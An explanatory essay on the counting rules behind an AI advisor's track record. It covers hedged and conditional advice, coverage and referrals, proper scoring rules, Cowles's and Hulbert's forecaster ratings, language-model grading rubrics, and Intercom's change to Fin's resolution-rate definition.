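# Deciding What Counts as an AI Advisor's Decision When Building Its Track Record

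## What goes into an advisor's track record

An advisor's track record is a summary of how its past advice turned out, most often the percentage of cases in which the advice was right. The advisor may be an AI system or, in older cases, a person or a publication. It recommends an action but leaves the acting to the person or organisation that receives the advice, called the decision-maker. Before anyone can calculate the percentage, someone has to settle what the advice was, which cases belong in the record and what to compare the advice with.

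In a hypothetical case, a purchasing manager asks an AI system whether to sign a two-year contract with a new supplier. The system advises her to sign if the audit is clean. The audit finds one minor fault in the paperwork. A month later, after receiving the supplier's latest accounts, the system advises against signing. The manager needs the parts, so she signs for six months and half the volume. Over those six months, the supplier delivers late twice and otherwise on time.

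To judge whether the AI's first answer was right, a scorer has to decide whether an audit with one minor fault counts as clean. If it doesn't, the AI never advised the manager to sign in these circumstances, and there may be nothing to score. Scoring the second answer requires deciding whether two late deliveries make a bad supplier. The manager also followed neither piece of advice, since the six-month contract for half the volume was her own idea.

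People rely on such records when they cannot check an advisor themselves. Buyers of AI systems look at vendors' performance figures. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that many buyers cannot depend on these figures, because vendors usually develop a system for a different population or task. Patients and other individual users often have only their own impressions, which are a poor guide. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback did not adjust their reliance on an assistant to match its quality.

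Regulators use track records to decide how much to delegate. In a Utah pilot, software from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) loosens the human checks in stages. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, then every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, then 5–10% of renewals each month. When the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended agreements of this kind as controlled tests of safety and governance. The conclusions such a test can support depend on how the people running it turn the software's recommendations into numbers.

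### From advice to score

The route from advice to score has six steps. The advisor gives advice; someone fixes it as an entry; the decision-maker acts on it or does not; an outcome follows; someone grades the advice against the outcome; and someone averages the grades. An entry is one scored item in the record, a piece of advice in a definite form paired with an outcome. With $a_i$ for the advice in entry $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome, $s$ for the grading rule and $n$ for the number of entries, the track record is

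$$\text{record} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i, y_i).$$

The formula leaves every one of its symbols open. A counting rule is a stated convention for filling them in.

The first difficulty is recording $a_i$, because advisors give advice in ordinary language. "Sign if the audit is clean" is conditional advice. A record-keeper could enter it as it stands, shorten it to "sign", or read it as a forecast that a supplier with a clean audit will deliver. "Probably worth signing, though the accounts look thin" is hedged advice. It favors signing but leaves room for not signing, so the record-keeper has to decide whether it counts as an answer.

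If an advisor revises its advice, there is also a choice of which version to record. A revision is a change the advisor openly makes to its own earlier advice, as distinct from someone altering the stored record. The purchasing manager's advisor gave two answers a month apart. The record could hold the first, the last, or whichever was current on the day she signed. The choice affects the track record because, if the supplier turns out badly, the first answer was wrong and the last was right.

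Some cases don't count toward $n$ because they produce no clear answer. The advisor may decline, hand the question to a human or attach a condition that is never met. Coverage is the share of all cases put to the advisor that become scored entries. The Utah pilot shows why readers need to see coverage next to the score. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software did not approve renewal in the other 28%. Physicians found 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. If the 69% applies to all the unapproved requests, physicians agreed with about 85% of the software's decisions overall, compared with 91% of its renewal recommendations.

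The outcome $y_i$ needs a definition too. For a supplier it might be on-time delivery over six months or over two years, and a firm that does well on the first may fail on the second. In Utah the early measure is physicians' opinion of the recommendation. The patient's later health is harder to measure, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, said that most measures of benefit would come in later phases. Physicians' opinions are quick to collect, but they differ. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reported that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the 9% shortfall in agreement may therefore reflect disagreement between physicians, which no software could remove.

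An advisor's track record also depends on who grades its decisions. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, though the state has since begun an independent review. When the first reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Accepting either physician's approval therefore raises the approval rate from 91% to 97% without any change in the software.

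Averaging an advisor's results requires a judgment about how much each decision should count. A plain average gives a box of printer paper the same weight as a factory's main steel contract, so an advisor that does well on small purchases and badly on large ones can have a good record even though the owner is unhappy with it.

### Advice and action

When a system acts by itself, its track record can start from the results of its actions. A trading program that buys shares, for example, makes the gain or loss that follows. With an advisor, another person decides what to do before there is a result. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which the AI system provides a prediction or recommendation and people can follow it or ignore it and make their own decision.

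In the notation of causal inference, let $A$ be the action the advisor recommends, $D$ the action the decision-maker takes, and $Y(d)$ the outcome that would follow from action $d$. Only $Y(D)$ happens. A system that acts by itself has $D = A$, so we can observe the result of its choice. But when a decision-maker departs from an advisor's recommendation, $Y(A)$ is a counterfactual outcome, meaning one that would have happened had the decision-maker acted differently or had nobody given any advice. In the supplier case, $D$ was a half-size contract, so the results of signing in full and of walking away are both counterfactual.

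How often this matters depends on how often people depart from the AI's advice, and they often do. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk-assessment tool that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and 24% of the 948 cases where the judge did.

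The trial also shows that a recommendation can be impossible to score even when the judge agrees with it. The researchers judge whether a decision was correct by how the arrestee would behave if released without cash bail, such as whether the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Among the 948 cases in which the judge saw the tool's recommendation, the judge ordered cash bail in 243. The tool had also recommended bail in 173 of these, but nobody can say whether it was necessary because nobody saw what the arrestee would have done without it. Trials of this design cannot supply that missing outcome for any individual case, though they can compare advised with unadvised decision-makers across many cases.

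An advisor's accuracy also differs from its usefulness, because a human decides what to do with the advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) observe in *The Value of AI Advice* that developers train AI advisors to make the most accurate decisions as if the AI decided alone. But advice can improve an expert's judgement only where it contradicts that judgement. Suppose an expert handles 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. An advisor that is right on the same 80 and wrong on the same 20 has 80% accuracy but can't correct any of the expert's mistakes. An advisor that is right on only 60 cases, including the 20 the expert gets wrong, could remove every mistake if it gave advice only on those 20. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore argue that a less accurate model can be the better advisor for a particular expert. An accuracy record is still evidence of whether the advice was sound, but it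 doesn't measure how much the advisor helped.

The Utah software starts as an advisor and, under the agreement, later authorises renewals by itself. Physicians' verdicts on its recommendations are reasonably good evidence of how it will perform in the later phases, because the physicians grade the output itself. The safety record is weaker evidence. The Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents by the time of its status page, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, so that record reflects the practitioners' work as well as the software's.

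### Grading a probability

Some advice comes with a number attached, and then the grade can reflect how confident the advisor was. The Brier loss is the squared gap between a stated probability $p$ and the result $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier loss} = (p - y)^2.$$

A lower loss is better. If an advisor gives a supplier an 80% chance of delivering on time and the supplier does, the loss is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. If the supplier doesn't, the loss is $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$.

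The Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a forecaster expects to do best on by reporting its true belief. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability $q$ and reports $p$, its expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $p = q$, and the second does not depend on the report. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

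Similar-looking scores lack this property. If the score used the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$ instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration. Counting advice as right or wrong has a milder version of this fault. Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same mark if the event happens, so the advisor gains nothing by being candid about its doubts.

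A proper scoring rule applies only to the grading step. It needs a probability, so it can't score advice like "sign if the audit is clean," and it doesn't affect which cases someone leaves out before grading.

### The example log

In a hypothetical log, a company asks an AI advisor 100 questions over a year, each about whether to sign with a particular supplier. Advice to sign is right if the supplier later performs well, and advice to decline is right if the supplier performs badly.

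| Kind of response | Consultations | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| Firm advice | 40 | Right in 28, wrong in 12 |
| Hedged advice | 20 | Leaned the right way in 11, the wrong way in 9 |
| Conditional advice | 15 | Condition met in 6, of which 4 right and 2 wrong; condition not met in 9 |
| Revised advice | 15 | First answer right in 6; final answer right in 12 |
| Referred to a human | 10 | No advice from the AI |
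| Total | 100 | |

Only the 40 firm answers clearly belong in the record. Each of the other 60 consultations needs a rule for how to count it, and different rules produce very different accuracy figures.

For simplicity, the log assumes that the company can see each supplier's later performance whether or not it signed the contract, as it could if a trade registry published every supplier's deliveries. Real buyers seldom have such a registry. A company that follows advice to decline a contract rarely learns how the supplier would have done, so it can usually grade only the advice to sign.

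Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and it is common wherever a decision controls what anyone later sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice among the areas where it arises; for instance, only patients who were sent for testing have a final diagnosis. In one of the paper's constructed examples, every model in a range accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases have the same result. Such data contain no failures to learn from, even if many of the rejected cases would have failed.

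The assumption also implies that a supplier performs equally well with or without the company's business, although a large order can overwhelm a small firm. In the nine conditional cases where the condition was not met, the assumption lets the company use the supplier's actual performance as the outcome, but the company has no advice for that situation to compare it with.

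## Scoring hedged and incomplete advice

Suppose the AI advisor in the example log told the company that a supplier was "probably worth signing, though the accounts look thin", and the supplier went bankrupt three months later. The company could count this as wrong advice to sign, while the AI's vendor could point to the warning and count it as right. To avoid this dispute, the company needs a rule for scoring hedged advice before it learns how the supplier did.

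Record-keepers mostly use three methods to score hedged or incomplete advice. They ask readers to grade how strongly the advice leans, fill gaps in the advice with default rules, or write a rubric, which lists the mark a grader should give each kind of answer.

### Grading how far advice leans

*Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) covered 24 financial publications from January 1928 to June 1932. As a group, they fell 4% a year short of the average result of random guessing. The economist Alfred Cowles also created 24 imaginary records by moving in and out of the market at random. The blog The Irrelevant Investor quotes him as reporting that the best real forecasters did no better than the best imaginary ones.

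Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, followed 11 of these forecasters for longer, seven of them until July 1943. The later paper, which the French website *Bibliographie financière* reproduces, explains how he turned their prose into numbers. Two readers independently graded each forecast by how bullish or bearish it seemed, that is, how strongly it pointed to rising or falling prices. Cowles averaged the two grades and imagined an investor who acted on the result. A fully bullish forecast put all the investor's funds in stocks, a half-bullish one put in three quarters, a half-bearish one a quarter, and a fully bearish one nothing. If $b$ is the averaged grade, running from $-1$ for fully bearish to $1$ for fully bullish, then

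$$\text{share in stocks} = \frac{1+b}{2}.$$

When the market changes by a fraction $r$ in a week, the investor's money grows by $r(1+b)/2$. Cowles compared this with a "random forecasting record", which always has half its funds in stocks and so grows by $r/2$. The forecaster's advantage for the week is the difference:

$$\frac{r(1+b)}{2} - \frac{r}{2} = \frac{br}{2}.$$

If the market rises 10%, a fully bullish forecaster beats the random record by 5 percentage points and a fully bearish one trails it by 5. A doubtful forecaster, with $b = 0$, always matches the random record. Hedged advice therefore stays in the record, but it affects the score only to the extent that it is bullish or bearish.

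The weekly results compound. In Cowles's worked example, a hypothetical forecaster is fully invested in a week when the market rises 20%, out of the market in a week when it rises 25%, and fully invested in a week when it falls 20%. In the other two weeks he has half his funds in stocks, like the random record. He finishes 14% behind the random record, although the market is up 8% over the five weeks.

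This method hides disagreement between readers because it averages their grades. If one reader grades a forecast half-bullish and the other half-bearish, it enters the record as doubtful, just as it would if both had found it doubtful. The score also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who expects even a small rise maximizes their expected advantage in any one week by sounding fully bullish, because that advantage grows in proportion to $b$. The absolute-difference score for probabilities also rewards exaggeration.

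In a passage of the later study quoted by Stockopedia, Cowles called the wording of many forecasts "indefinite" and said that a forecaster could often argue afterwards for a different reading. He left out the forecasters' names because publishing them might have set off a dispute over what they had meant. A second reader protects a record from one person's quirks, but hindsight can influence both readers if they grade a forecast after the market has moved.

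The later study covered 6,904 forecasts, of which 4,712 were bullish, 1,107 doubtful and 1,085 bearish, over a period in which the market lost about a third of its value. The 11 forecasters beat the random record by only 0.2% a year on average. The best beat it by 6.02% a year, but Cowles discounted this result because one of the 11 had to come first. He then traced that forecaster's advice back to 1903 and found that following it for 40 years would have earned 3.3% a year more than holding the stocks in the Dow Jones industrial average. He doubted that this was entirely luck.

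Even when readers agree on what a forecaster meant, the scoring method can determine whether the forecaster looks skilled. Cowles's first study also covered 90 market calls by William Peter Hamilton, editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, 45 were right and 45 wrong, and following them from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, while the Dow Jones average returned 15.5%. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reexamined Hamilton's editorials and reached the opposite conclusion, that his advice earned good returns for the risk involved. Dimanid and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, fault Cowles's test for comparing returns without adjusting for risk. An investor who is sometimes out of the market takes less risk than one who is always in it, so a lower return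 can still be a sign of skill.

### Default rules for vague newsletters

The Hulbert Financial Digest, a service that rates investment newsletters, builds the portfolio a subscriber would have if she followed each newsletter's advice. Many newsletters don't specify how much of each stock to buy or what to sell to pay for it. Hulbert Ratings' *Methodology for Dealing with Ambiguous Advice* lists the assumptions the service makes when a newsletter's advice is missing or vague, and clear advice always overrides these assumptions.

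Suppose that a newsletter lists 50 stocks, 25 rated "buy" and 25 rated "hold", and says nothing else. Hulbert starts with a hypothetical \$100,000 and works as follows:

1. It keeps only the most highly rated stocks, so the 25 "holds" drop out.
2. It invests all the money, with no cash in reserve, and doesn't borrow to buy more (no "margin").
3. It gives each stock equal weight, which comes to \$4,000 each.
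4. If the newsletter adds a 26th "buy" without saying what to sell, Hulbert trims the other positions until all 26 are equal, at about \$3,846 each.
5. If the newsletter downgrades a stock from "buy" to "hold", Hulbert sells it and puts the money into the remaining "buys".

Hulbert Ratings also has to choose a price for each trade, which its *How We Calculate Newsletters' Track Records* bases on when an anonymous subscriber could first have acted. That way, a newsletter gets no credit for a price rise that happened before its readers could buy. If the advice arrives before the New York Stock Exchange opens, Hulbert uses the average of that day's high and low prices. If it arrives during trading, Hulbert uses the closing price, and if it arrives after the close, the average of the next day's high and low. Hulbert then makes the price slightly worse to allow for the gap between buying and selling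 prices, and deducts a commission.

Newsletter editors have objected most to the treatment of "hold" as a sale. Howard Ruff, editor of *The Ruff Times*, described recommending the drug company Squibb at \$64 and downgrading it to "hold" at \$70, after which it rose to \$90. Under Hulbert's method, the stock would be sold at \$70 and Ruff's record would miss the rest of the rise. Hulbert Ratings replied that the money would go into the stocks that Ruff rated more highly at the time. Squibb gained about 29% between \$70 and \$90, so, ignoring trading costs, the rule hurts Ruff's record only if his "buys" gained less than that. Hulbert argues that, in that case, Ruff shouldn't have downgraded Squibb.

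Hulbert also argues that if a newsletter rated IBM "buy" in January 1980 and "hold" ever since, only people who subscribed that January would own the stock because of the newsletter. Anyone who joined later would never have received advice to buy it.

Hulbert's reply is a valid defense of a portfolio score. But "hold" was good advice for a subscriber who already owned Squibb, and Ruff gets no credit for it in Hulbert's record. An AI advisor could raise the same problem by telling a company, "This supplier is fine to keep, but I wouldn't choose them today." That is a "yes" for a company already under contract and a "no" for one that isn't, so a scorer has to decide which customer the record is for.

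Even a precise number can be ambiguous. Just before the stock market crash of October 1987, one newsletter recommended having 5% of a portfolio in put options, which gain value when prices fall. By its next issue, in mid-November, the crash had pushed the options up to nearly 50% of the portfolio. The new issue told subscribers to "continue to have 5%" in put options. Subscribers could take this to mean selling most of the options to get back to 5%, or keeping everything they had bought with the original 5%. If the options then lost half their value, a subscriber who kept them all would lose about 25% of her portfolio, and one who cut back would lose 2.5%.

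Hulbert tells editors who dislike its assumptions to say what they mean. With default rules, unlike after-the-fact interpretation, the advisor knows in advance how vague advice will count and can avoid the default by being specific. The rules also leave Hulbert little room to favor anyone, which has mattered more since 2016, when it began charging each newsletter it audits the same fee.

### Rubrics for language models

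A test of a language model can involve thousands of written answers, so researchers usually have another language model grade them against a rubric. Some rubrics ignore hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to disregard "linguistic cues" and to count even a random guess as an attempt, so "It might be Lyon" gets the same mark as "Lyon". This method, scoring by lean, makes sense for researchers who measure a model's confidence separately from its accuracy.

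*EmbGen* (2026) gives hedged answers partial credit. Its rubric has three grades, "Strong", "Adequate" and "Weak", and an answer that says "maybe" where the reference answer is definite typically gets "Adequate". *Cortex* (2026) puts answers too vague to make a factual claim in a third category, "not attempted", along with refusals.

When a rubric has a "not attempted" category, hedging can keep a wrong answer from being marked incorrect. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives an example in which the correct number is about 120,000. Its rubric marks "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, because the vaguer answer neither confirms nor contradicts the correct one. If the final score is accuracy among attempted answers, adding "around" excludes the answer from the score.

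Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, use a score that makes this less attractive. Their test has 1,000 short factual questions, and its grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let $c$ be the number correct, $a$ the number attempted and $n$ the total. The score $F$ is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions, $c/n$, and accuracy over attempted questions, $c/a$:

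$$F = \frac{2}{\dfrac{n}{c}+\dfrac{a}{c}} = \frac{2c}{a+n}.$$

A model that skips hard questions raises $c/a$ but lowers $c/n$. However, the formula is biased toward guessing. Turning a non-attempt into an answer adds 1 to the denominator and an expected $2p$ to the numerator, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, so the score rises on average when $p > F/2$. A model scoring 60% raises its expected score by giving any answer with more than a 30% chance of being right, even though most answers with a chance near 30% would be wrong.

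Rubrics also differ over answers that name several candidates. Under the SimpleQA Verified rubric, a hedged answer can pass if it commits to one candidate, but an answer that lists several without committing to one counts as not attempted. The rubric in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* accepts an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the correct one, and a grader could take "covers" to include a list that contains the right answer.

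Language models following a rubric can disagree about hedges, much as Cowles's readers could. Haas and colleagues looked for problems with the grader from an earlier version of the test. They had it mark each response ten times, with settings that made its output more random, and read the responses whose marks varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes of this variation. One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the correct answer was seven. The model replied that the show gave no exact number but that he had been there a very long time. The grader was inconsistent about whether this reply counted as an attempt to answer.

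### Answers that leave something out

A definite answer can still be incomplete. If a client asks how to claim a tax relief and the AI explains the rules correctly but omits the deadline, the client may lose the relief. *Cortex* marks incomplete answers as incorrect. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) includes a rubric that gives 1 for a complete and accurate answer and 0 for everything else, including partly correct answers and refusals. *EmbGen* is more lenient and rates an answer "Adequate" if it covers the main point but misses one secondary detail.

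Another solution is to score completeness and accuracy separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images. For each question, human annotators listed the facts that a good answer must include. A grader then checked whether the answer included those facts and whether it contradicted anything known to be true. The answer counted as accurate only if it passed both checks. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black.

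GPT-5's answers covered the essential facts 59.9% of the time and avoided contradictions 64.7% of the time, but did both only 44.1% of the time. By subtraction, about 16% of its answers were complete but contained a contradiction, about 21% contained no contradiction but were incomplete, and about 20% failed both checks. A reader who sees only the combined score of 44.1% can't tell how often each problem occurred. The top model also differed by measure. Gemini 3 Pro had the best coverage of essential facts, GPT-5 mini had the fewest contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest combined score.

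Financial advice shows how much a strict standard for completeness can change a headline error rate. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 AI models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings and reported that they made mistakes 57% of the time, a figure that excludes one retired model. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Saturn asked each question five times and passed a response only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose chatbots are unreliable.

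Many of the failures were omissions. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of them, and other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and out-of-date regulatory guidance for 2.3%. If each failed response has one recorded cause and the same proportions apply to the 17 models, then about 32% of all responses failed because they were incomplete and about 25% failed for other reasons. The average pass rate of 43% would then rise to about 59% if incomplete answers got half credit, 63% if they were excluded, and 75% if they were counted as right.

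The 75% figure would be too generous, since leaving out a deadline can cost a client as much as getting it wrong. But "wrong 57% of the time" is misleading too. Randall opens by calling the answers "incorrect or incomplete", while the headline calls them "wrong". Professional Adviser's title, *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), also drops the distinction.

A rule that requires every element to be right is also hardest on questions with many elements. If a model gets each required element right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a five-element question 59% of the time and a ten-element question 35% of the time. In Saturn's test, average accuracy fell from 54% on the easiest questions to 12% on multi-part questions with interacting tax rules. Each part of the hard questions may well have been harder too, but the pass rule would have widened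 the gap anyway.

### Lists of possibilities

Doctors and AI systems often respond to symptoms with a list of possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis. Top-one scoring counts the list as right only if its first entry is correct. Top-$k$ scoring counts it as right if the correct condition is anywhere among the first $k$ entries.

Suppose an AI system assigns a 40% probability to muscle strain as the cause of a patient's chest pain, 25% to acid reflux and 15% to angina. If its probabilities are accurate and it gives lists like this to many patients, its top-one accuracy is 40% and its top-three accuracy is 80%. The 80% is relevant to a doctor who can test for all three conditions, while the 40% is relevant to a patient at home who will act on only one. Adding entries can never lower a top-$k$ score, so if the record doesn't limit the length of the list, an advisor can improve its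 score by naming as many conditions as possible.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a generous list score can be from what users get. The researchers gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

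The researchers counted an answer as right if it named any condition on a list they had compiled from four doctors' suggestions. By this measure, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The question of what to do had only one right choice out of five. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

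The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario, partly because users didn't tell them everything. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

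A vendor could therefore report about two thirds of these conversations as successes because a right condition came up somewhere, even though about two thirds of the individual suggestions were wrong. The 34.0% of suggestions that were right could differ from the share of first suggestions that were right, since a model might put its best suggestion first. But it's a better guide than the any-match score to what happens when a person without medical training has to choose. Current models are much more capable than those Bean and colleagues tested in 2024. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

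The any-match rule helped the users less because they listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A fair comparison between advisors requires the same limit on list length for each.

### The 20 hedged cases

In the example log, 11 of the AI's 20 hedged answers leaned the right way and 9 leaned the wrong way. The AI also gave 40 firm answers, 28 of which were right. The table adds the hedged answers to the firm ones under six different rules.

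| Rule for hedged answers | Credit for the 20 hedges | Scored entries | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advisor chooses the reading afterwards | 20 | 60 | 80% |
| Leave hedges out | none | 40 | 70% |
| Score by lean | 11 | 60 | 65% |
| Three quarters for a right lean, one quarter for a wrong one | 10.5 | 60 | 64% |
| Half for a right lean, nothing for a wrong one | 5.5 | 60 | 56% |
| Count every hedge as wrong | 0 | 60 | 47% |

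Cowles's forecasters could have scored 80% if every unclear forecast had been read in their favor. The row with three-quarter and one-quarter credit uses Cowles's scale for a half-strength lean, and gives almost the same result as scoring by lean because the right and wrong leans nearly cancel out.

Scoring by lean is the most useful of these rules for a company that must decide whether to sign, because the lean is the best guide the AI gave it. Leaving hedges out gives a fair figure for firm advice, as long as the company reports that the figure covers only 40 of the 100 consultations. Without that number, the rule rewards the AI for hedging whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 70%, since each hedge keeps a below-average case out of the record.

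None of the rules can show that the AI's leans were worth much. Someone tossing a coin would get 11 or more right out of 20 about 41% of the time. Had the AI stated a 60% probability for each lean, its average Brier loss would have been

$$\frac{11 \times (0.6-1)^2 + 9 \times (0.6-0)^2}{20} = 0.25,$$

which is exactly what it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

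## Which cases count: refusals, handoffs and unanswered questions

In the example log, the AI referred 10 of the 100 consultations to a human. It gave no advice in those cases, so nobody can mark it wrong, but the company didn't get an answer from it either. The AI also gave 40 firm answers, 28 of which were right. Its accuracy is 70% (28 of 40) if the company leaves the referrals out and 56% (28 of 50) if it includes them. A manager can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a firm answer and the second to see how often asking the AI produced a right one.

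Over the whole log, leaving out the referrals cuts the denominator from 100 consultations to 90, which raises any success rate by a ninth. For example, 54 successes would be 54% of 100 but 60% of 90.

### Coverage and error rate

If an advisor receives $n$ questions, answers $a$ of them and gets $c$ right, its coverage is $a/n$, and

$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{a}{n} \times \frac{c}{a},$$

so the share of all questions it gets right is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy on the questions it answers. An advisor that may decline can usually raise its accuracy by lowering its coverage. Suppose an advisor receives 100 questions and can sort them by how sure it is. It would be right on 38 of the 40 it is surest about, 24 of the next 30, 12 of the next 20 and 3 of the last 10.

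| Questions it answers | Coverage | Right answers | Error rate on answered questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 40 it is surest about | 40% | 38 | 5% |
| The top 70 | 70% | 62 | 11% |
| The top 90 | 90% | 74 | 18% |
| All 100 | 100% | 77 | 23% |

The error rate falls only because this advisor's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If it declined questions at random, it would be wrong on about 23% of the questions it answered, however many it declined.

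The best level of coverage depends on what happens to the declined questions. If they go to a human who is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, the company gets 77 right answers when the AI answers everything, 84.5 on average when it answers the top 70, and 83 when it answers only the top 40. The AI should decline the questions that the human is more likely to get right. But questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If the human would get only 2 of the last 10 right, the AI should answer those itself, even though it would get only 3 right.

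### Fin's resolution rate

In the summer of 2026, Intercom changed which conversations count toward the resolution rate of Fin, its AI system that answers customers' questions for other companies. The company is now also called Fin, and Deutscher (2026) reported on its sale that June in *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for \$3.6B*.

The resolution rate is the number of conversations Fin resolves divided by the number in which it is "involved". Intercom used to count Fin as involved whenever it was active in a conversation, but now counts it only if it had an opportunity to answer. In the example on Intercom's help page, *Update to Fin performance metrics*, a company has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin is active in 750, has the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolves 250.

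| Metric | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate (the two multiplied) | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

Intercom made the change because the old figures made it hard to see how well Fin was performing and what to do about it. A low resolution rate could mean that Fin was giving bad answers and the company should improve its help articles, or that the company's rules were sending conversations to staff before Fin could answer. Two companies getting equally good answers from Fin could have very different resolution rates if one sent every billing question to a person.

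This is a good reason, because Fin can't resolve a conversation that it isn't allowed to answer, and counting such conversations against it doesn't measure how well it answers. Intercom also told users whether each figure would rise or fall, kept the automation rate and billing unchanged, and added a breakdown of why Fin had no opportunity to answer. For about a month, users could switch their standard dashboards between the old and new definitions.

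Whether the new rate is comparable between companies depends on why the 250 conversations dropped out. In some, the customer wrote "Hi" and never asked anything, so there was nothing to resolve. Others went to staff because the company had hit its usage limit for Fin, and those questions are probably much like the rest. Questions sent to staff by escalation rules are probably less typical, because companies are likely to write those rules for topics that Fin handles badly or where a mistake would be serious. A conversation also drops out when the customer requests a person before asking a question, even if they do so because Fin gave them a bad answer the week before.

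Suppose that 100 of the 500 conversations in Intercom's example are about refunds, and Fin resolves only 10 of them. The company adds a rule that sends refund questions straight to staff. Fin now resolves 240 of the 400 conversations it can answer, so its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%. Under the old definition, the resolution rate would have fallen from 33% to 32%, and the automation rate falls from 25% to 24%. The new rule may well be good for customers, since 90 of them no longer have to read an unhelpful answer about their refund. But Fin's answers are the same as before, and a buyer who compared this 60% with another company's 50% could easily take the higher rate to mean better answers.

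Since August 3, 2026, the standard dashboards have used only the new definition, while custom reports that companies built before then still use the old one. So a company could find 33% in one report and 50% in another for the same month. Data under the new definition go back only to October 2025, so a comparison with an earlier period has to use the old definition for both periods.

### Customers who leave without replying

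The resolution rate also depends on what Intercom counts as a resolution. Its pricing page, *Fin pricing: Outcomes*, distinguishes two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says the answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, and Intercom treats 24 hours of silence as leaving. Intercom charges \$0.99 for either. The table gives its rules for some less obvious cases, and Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains these rules more fully.

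| What happens | Resolution? | Charge? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gets an answer, is frustrated and leaves | Yes | Yes |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts it | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | No | No |
| Fin passes the conversation to staff under a general escalation rule | No | No |
| Fin completes a procedure that the company configured to end in a handoff | No | Yes |
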